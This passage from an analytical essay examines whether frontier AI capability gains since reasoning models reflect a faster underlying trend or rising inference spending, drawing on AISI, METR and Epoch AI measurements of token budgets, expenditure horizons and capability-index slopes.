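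A follow-up in the summer of 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, estimated how much longer the tasks become. These are the 80% time horizons for hacking tasks at two budgets, with the maximum tokens per human hour worked out from them:

| Models | Token budget | 80% time horizon | Tokens per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current frontier | 2.5 million | about 2 hours | 1.3 million |
| Current frontier | 50 million | about 14 hours | 3.6 million |
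| One recent model | 2.5 million | about 40 minutes | 3.8 million |
| One recent model | 50 million | about 4 hours | 12.5 million |

The budget grew twentyfold while task length grew six- or sevenfold, so the maximum cost relative to task length roughly tripled. This is inference scaling in Redwood's sense, but the cost started as a very low share of human cost. An engineer's wages for a 14-hour task would be $1,680, and even a $60 run would cost under 4% of that. The $60 limit comes from the March tests, so newer models may cost more or less.

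Comparing models at the same budget favors Redwood. AISI had estimated that, with the limit fixed at 2.5 million tokens, the frontier horizon on hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. Newer models were completing longer tasks with no more tokens, so if the price per token stayed the same, the maximum share of human cost was halving every 4.7 months. This is approximate because token prices differ between models. The trend among models from the past year was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The budget therefore affects how fast progress appears to be, but the progress at each budget comes from better models, not a rising limit.

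AISI also looked for the smallest number of tokens that any agent had needed to solve each task, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. The minimum rose with human time according to a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^0.7 to 1.0

With these exponents, a task eight times as long needs between 4.3 and 8 times as many tokens. At a constant price per token, its cost as a share of human cost therefore stays the same or falls, by nearly half at most. This estimate is the closest anyone has come to measuring the straight part of Redwood's curve.

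There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on AISI's fitted exponent. AISI counted the cheapest success by any of 11 models on its own tasks and any of 20 on METR's, which leaves out failed attempts and may include lucky successes. It also gives a looser summary, in which a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. Read literally, each step uses about a thousand times as many tokens for 40 to 60 times the work, which would be much steeper than the fitted exponent. AISI had not yet published the full analysis.

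### Where the extra spending buys little

The gains from larger budgets depend heavily on the kind of task. These are the gains that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, whose lead author works at AISI, found beyond the largest token limits in common use:

| Benchmark | Typical limit | Raised limit | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
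| TerminalBench (terminal tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the limit produced almost no gain, which is the flat part of the curve that Ord described. The table also shows that the gain from a higher limit depends heavily on where the usual limit is set. Evaluators already allow software agents many millions of tokens, so most of the benefit comes before the usual limit, while the usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam cuts models off early. The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied by about 11 points in either direction across models and conditions.

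The two oldest models in the FrontierMath test, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off earlier than most of their successors. That fits Redwood's expectation that better models can use larger budgets before their returns shrink. The test doesn't show that the extra spending was economical, because the researchers measured tokens and did not compare their cost with the cost of human labor.

### The budget at which people become the better buy

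METR (2026) made that comparison in July 2026 using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since 2024, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates from an AI model to calculate that each further 1% speedup takes roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

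METR then had agents built on six models try to improve a recent record, spending up to about $10,000 on each. It looked for what it called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent's improvement equaled what people would have achieved for the same money. At that budget, the agent's cost is 100% of the human cost.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR remeasured their solutions, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models' horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 the highest. The newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but their progress was log-linear in spending, while people's was roughly proportional to it. An agent with that kind of curve must fall behind people at some budget. GPT-5.5 found a speedup of about 1%, so if its run cost the full $10,000, it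 cost four times as much as the equivalent human work.

METR explains the pattern by comparing it to picking apples. Agents can reach only some kinds of improvement, and once they have made those, running them again adds little. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted training settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's worth accepting into the project, which makes the agents look somewhat worse than their expenditure horizons suggest.

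These results support Ord's view, since on a hard problem agents became more expensive than humans after only a few thousand dollars of spending. But inference was a small part of the cost. Agents had constant access to 32 GPUs, and experiments on them accounted for roughly 70% to 90% of most runs' cost. METR thinks the agents used the GPUs wastefully, though it doubts a cheaper setup would have raised the best speedup.

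The estimate of human cost affects the result even more. GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon would be $160 if a 1% speedup cost people $1,000, and $9,400 if it cost them $10,000. METR thinks its $2,500 estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out background thinking and research that contributors borrowed from others.

An expenditure horizon is undefined if an agent beats people at every budget, because the two curves never cross. In a separate note on such measures, METR (2026) points out that the ratio of human to agent cost at a fixed score, which is the inverse of the share of human cost, still works in that case. The ratio is the same at every score only if the agent's curve and the human curve differ by a constant factor, and METR thinks that on most tasks today the agents' curves flatten sooner.

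### How far the human yardstick can be trusted

Much of the evidence depends on METR's time horizons, which are least reliable for the most capable models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview was still the latest addition in September, and the page had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR's data therefore can't show whether costs are growing faster than the work for tasks longer than about two working days.

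METR says its human time estimates for shorter tasks are probably longer than an expert would need in everyday work, because it mostly paid contractors who were new to the task. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did. An agent that costs 5% as much as such a contractor would cost 25% to 90% as much as a maintainer on the same wage.

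## A one-time step or a faster trend

When developers let models use more compute per question, scores rise. If that amount then stays fixed, later gains have to come from the same sources as before, such as more training compute and better data, and scores climb at their old rate. A chart of capability over time would show a jump, then a line parallel to the old one. If reasoning training instead gave developers a new source of yearly improvement, the line would become steeper and stay that way.

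If reasoning models brought a single jump, the best models in 2025 and 2026 should stay a constant distance ahead of the old trend, whereas if they started a faster trend, that lead should keep growing. But developers can also produce a steeper line by raising the inference budget every few months. On a chart that leaves out cost, this looks just like a faster trend, but it ends when customers refuse to pay higher bills.

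### Why the fast gains looked temporary

Reasoning training started small, which was one reason to expect a single rise. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* put DeepSeek's spending on reinforcement learning for R1 at about $1 million, when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model. At that scale, a tenfold increase, such as OpenAI made between o1 and o3 in about four months, barely changes the total cost. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions.

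Growth like that has to stop once reasoning training takes up a large part of all the compute a company can devote to a training run. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* tried to estimate when. It used an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, while the largest training runs of the time took more than 10²⁶. The time until the two meet is roughly

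years = log₁₀(C / R) / (g_R − g_C)

where C is the compute of the largest runs, R is the compute for reasoning training, and the two g's are the number of tenfold increases each goes through in a year. With C at 10²⁶, the gap is about 170-fold, or 2.2 tenfold increases. Reasoning training that grows tenfold every four months goes through three tenfold increases a year. Total training compute was growing about fourfold a year, or 0.6 of a tenfold increase. The gap therefore closes in 2.2 / 2.4 years, or about 11 months. If reasoning training grows tenfold every three months it takes 8 months, and if every five months, 15. Epoch AI expected the two to converge by 2026.

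After that, the compute used for reasoning training can grow no faster than total training compute. If each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points, as OpenAI's charts suggest for mathematics, the yearly gain from scaling up reasoning training falls to a fifth of its earlier level. The forecast therefore implied fast progress in 2025 and slower progress from some time in 2026, though Epoch AI said only that progress "may slow down".

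The starting figure is uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much reasoning training o1 or o3 received, and other developers' figures vary enormously. Nvidia used about 10²³ operations for the reinforcement learning of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, less than 1% of the compute used to train its base model. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was under 0.01%. Both models had first learned from the output of other reasoning models, so their figures are weak evidence of how much compute it takes to advance the frontier.

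Epoch AI also listed reasons the forecast could be wrong in either direction. Developers might run out of suitable training problems, or experiments might cost far more than the final training run. But if better data and algorithms had caused most of the gains so far, progress could continue after the growth in compute slowed.

### Testing the forecast on a capability index

Single tests are poorly suited to this question because the best models reach the top of each one within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests into one number per model, so models from different years can be compared on the same scale. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model can raise its ECI only by doing better on tests where other models score poorly.

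Indexes of this kind start from a formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly. For a mathematics index that it built for comparison, Epoch AI used

chance of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time-horizon formula. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded scores. The units are arbitrary. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by definition, and there is no human baseline.

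Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rates at about 8 points a year before that month and 15 after. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40%, but not until October 2024.

The bend in April 2024 is hard to attribute to reasoning models, since OpenAI announced o1 five months later. The early date may be a statistical artifact. If the trend actually jumped in September and then rose faster, a fitted line that can bend but not jump will place the bend too early.

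A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, avoids the problem by fitting separate lines to record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line rises 6. On 12 September 2024, the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. The jump is therefore 4.7 points, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Extended backward, the two lines cross in early February 2024, which fits the suspicion about the April date.

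These figures allow a direct test of the two shapes. The third column of this table extends Epoch AI's non-reasoning line past its last model, GPT-4.5. The fourth column adds the 4.7-point jump and nothing else. The last score comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra:

| Record-setting model | ECI | Old trend | One jump, then the old slope | Lead over the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
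| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 | 143.1 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 155.1 | 140.6 | 145.3 | 9.8 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 148.4 | 14.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 167 | 145.2 | 149.9 | 17.1 |

The values in the last column kept growing, whereas a one-time jump would have kept them near zero. By September 2026 the field was almost 22 points ahead of the old trend, or 3.4 years of progress at the old rate.

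The Astra row is the most useful because Epoch AI fitted its trend lines before the model came out. The line for reasoning models predicted 165.3 at the release date, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8.

The data so far also don't support the forecast of a slowdown in 2026. The record rose 12.4 points in the year from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro and 11.9 points in the next nine months, up to Astra, which works out to about 13 and then 16 points a year. Individual scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so the increase in the rate may be noise, but a fall to near the old slope would have been visible.

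The slowdown in compute may still have come on time. According to xAI's chart, its reinforcement learning already used about as much compute as pre-training in July 2025. If other companies reached that point within the following year, something else kept the trend steep. The cause could be better training methods or training on new kinds of task. In February 2026 Epoch AI wrote that much of the effort since o1 and o3 had gone into applying reinforcement learning outside mathematics and coding. The cause could also be higher spending per question, the only one of the three that would favor the "on trend" reading.

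### How firm the change in slope is

Two lines will always fit past data at least as well as one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested how well eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early part of the data, measured the curve's errors on models from the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

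The analysis covered the ECI, METR's time horizons, the mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML V2, a coding test. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. These lines showed a one-time jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. None of the eight curves tested had a jump with an unchanged slope, but the separate lines could have been parallel and were not.

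Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine an exact rate. They also filled in daily values between releases to check whether the apparent speed-up came from companies releasing models more often, and it did not.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is unlike the work that recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on. The faster trend may therefore be narrower than it appears from the headline figures, especially since the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. The result may also mean very little, because the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training.

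The timing of the break also doesn't identify its cause. Within a few months, developers gave models more inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and had models write thinking tokens. For this reason, Epoch AI describes the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models as less than clean. A chart of scores against dates can't separate the effects of these changes, however well the lines fit.

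### The index does not hold cost fixed

The ECI counts each model's strongest result across all its settings, according to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*. A model that needs a dollar per question therefore gets the same credit as one that reaches the same score for a cent. Several of the record-setters are OpenAI's Pro models, which use more compute per answer than the standard versions. These are their ECI scores:

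| Model | Standard | Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

The Pro models' advantage has grown, so part of the index's steep rise comes from extra spending. Without them, the index rose 16 points from o1 in December 2024 to the standard GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which lowers the rate only a little, to about 12 points a year instead of 14. This only partly corrects for the extra spending, because standard models can also cost more to run than their predecessors did.

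The figures that Gundlach and colleagues found for exam costs permit a rougher but fuller one. If the cost of running frontier models grows by a factor of S each year, and the cost of a fixed score falls by a factor of F, their equation implies that the share of progress due to higher spending is

share = ln S / (ln S + ln F)

They found S between 3 and 18 and F between 5 and 10, which puts the share between about a third (S = 3, F = 10) and two-thirds (S = 18, F = 5). Subtracting that share from the reasoning line's 14 points a year leaves between 5 and 9.5 points a year of progress at constant cost.

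This is the best case that progress stayed on trend. At the low end, improvement at a fixed budget has been no faster since o1 than before it. But the calculation applies results from three tests to a much broader index, and on two of them cost explained much less of the gain. The old slope of 6 points a year would also need correcting, since the models on that line did not all cost the same to run. Comparing the two slopes properly would require a cost-controlled index covering both periods.

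Such an index would take four steps to build:

1. For every model, test and effort setting, record the score along with the tokens used and the price at the time.
2. Choose several budgets, such as one cent, ten cents and a dollar per task, and keep each model's best score within each budget.
3. Combine the scores into one ability number per model at each budget, with the same kind of formula as before.
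4. Plot the best ability at each budget against release dates, and compare the slopes before and after September 2024.

If reasoning models sped up progress, the trend lines at fixed inference budgets would steepen along with the line for unlimited budgets. Only the unlimited-budget line would steepen if developers mostly just used more inference compute.

The main obstacle is a lack of data, because developers often publish scores without token counts and few people ran the older models at large budgets. Tests of long tasks would also need budgets set as a share of what a human would cost, since a dollar is ample for a multiple-choice question but very little for a day's programming.

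Parts of this exist. Gundlach and colleagues have the cost data for their three tests, but estimated a separate trend for each. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes a combined score with the average cost per task. The cost can vary widely for a single model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists an average of $1.42 per task at the lowest effort setting and $6.24 at the highest, 4.4 times as much.

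Astra's gain looks expensive or efficient depending on the comparison. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Astra tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for the top score at about 40% of the cost per task. It also scored 6 points higher than OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, but at 2.5 times the price per token.

### How long the extra cost lasts

Even if higher spending produced much of the rise, it could stay as steep for as long as spending can grow or costs can fall. Ord expects neither to be enough. In a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, he forecast "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Epoch AI accepts some of his reasoning and rejects the rest in its February 2026 reply, "How persistent is the inference cost burden?"

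Ord's first premise is that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, but longer reasoning costs money every time a model answers. Gains that depend on longer answers therefore permanently raise the cost of using the model. Epoch AI agrees that many gains depend on longer answers, because harder tasks often need more steps and reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more steps into each pass through the network, so the model has to write more. Epoch AI also thinks Ord may have underestimated how much inference matters, because his estimates mostly leave out best-of-N and similar methods.

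They disagree about whether the higher cost is permanent. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year. In its example, if an AI system can first rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000, the fastest rate would bring the cost down to $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. Ord studied what agents cost to run on METR's tasks, but he looked only at models that were at the frontier when they came out, so his data could not show how much cheaper the same work became later.

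Distillation and better chips make tokens cheaper, and Epoch AI also expects models to learn to reach the same answer in fewer tokens. Anthropic, for example, made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning much less wordy than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The ability of models to reason within a single pass also seems to be growing exponentially, so they would no longer need a long chain of thought for some questions that once required one. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to drive this improvement, and that it may require larger, more expensive models.

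It also gives reasons why the savings could slow. Models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, however well they learn from a larger one. Heavily distilled models also tend to be brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so measured costs may be falling faster than the cost of useful work.

Epoch AI has the better evidence on this point. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model released in July 2026, scored 156.2 on the index, slightly above GPT-5.2 Pro's score from seven months earlier.

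But the burden of inference costs can slow the growth of new abilities even if it fades for existing ones. As costs fall, a fixed budget buys better results each year, and developers have also been increasing the budget per task. By the estimate above, those increases produced between a third and two-thirds of recent progress. If customers stopped accepting them, the index's growth would slow from 14 points a year to between 5 and 9.5, even if costs kept falling as fast as before. Ord's forecast therefore requires only that spending per task can't keep growing at its recent rate, not that the burden be permanent.

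The best answer to that is Redwood Research's point that spending per task can keep rising if the tasks themselves get longer.

Ord's other premise is that more reinforcement learning now yields little improvement. This relies on the 10,000x estimate, which Epoch AI doubts. The index doesn't test the premise directly, but if returns were as poor as Ord calculated and the cheap early increases had ended by 2026, its trend line should have started to flatten, unless higher spending or other improvements compensated.

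A shortage of computing power could test both sides. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes that one is probably near if current trends continue, especially for agents that work with long contexts. It forecasts that frontier models will become more expensive for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller models that should soon match today's frontier. Such a shortage would make it harder for developers to keep raising budgets, as Ord expects, but most users might barely notice.

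Any slowdown would take a while to detect. OpenAI has already replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra's 167 may not stay the record for long. Epoch AI's trend reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, but the interval around it is so wide that a record still at 167 would not fall below the interval until late January.
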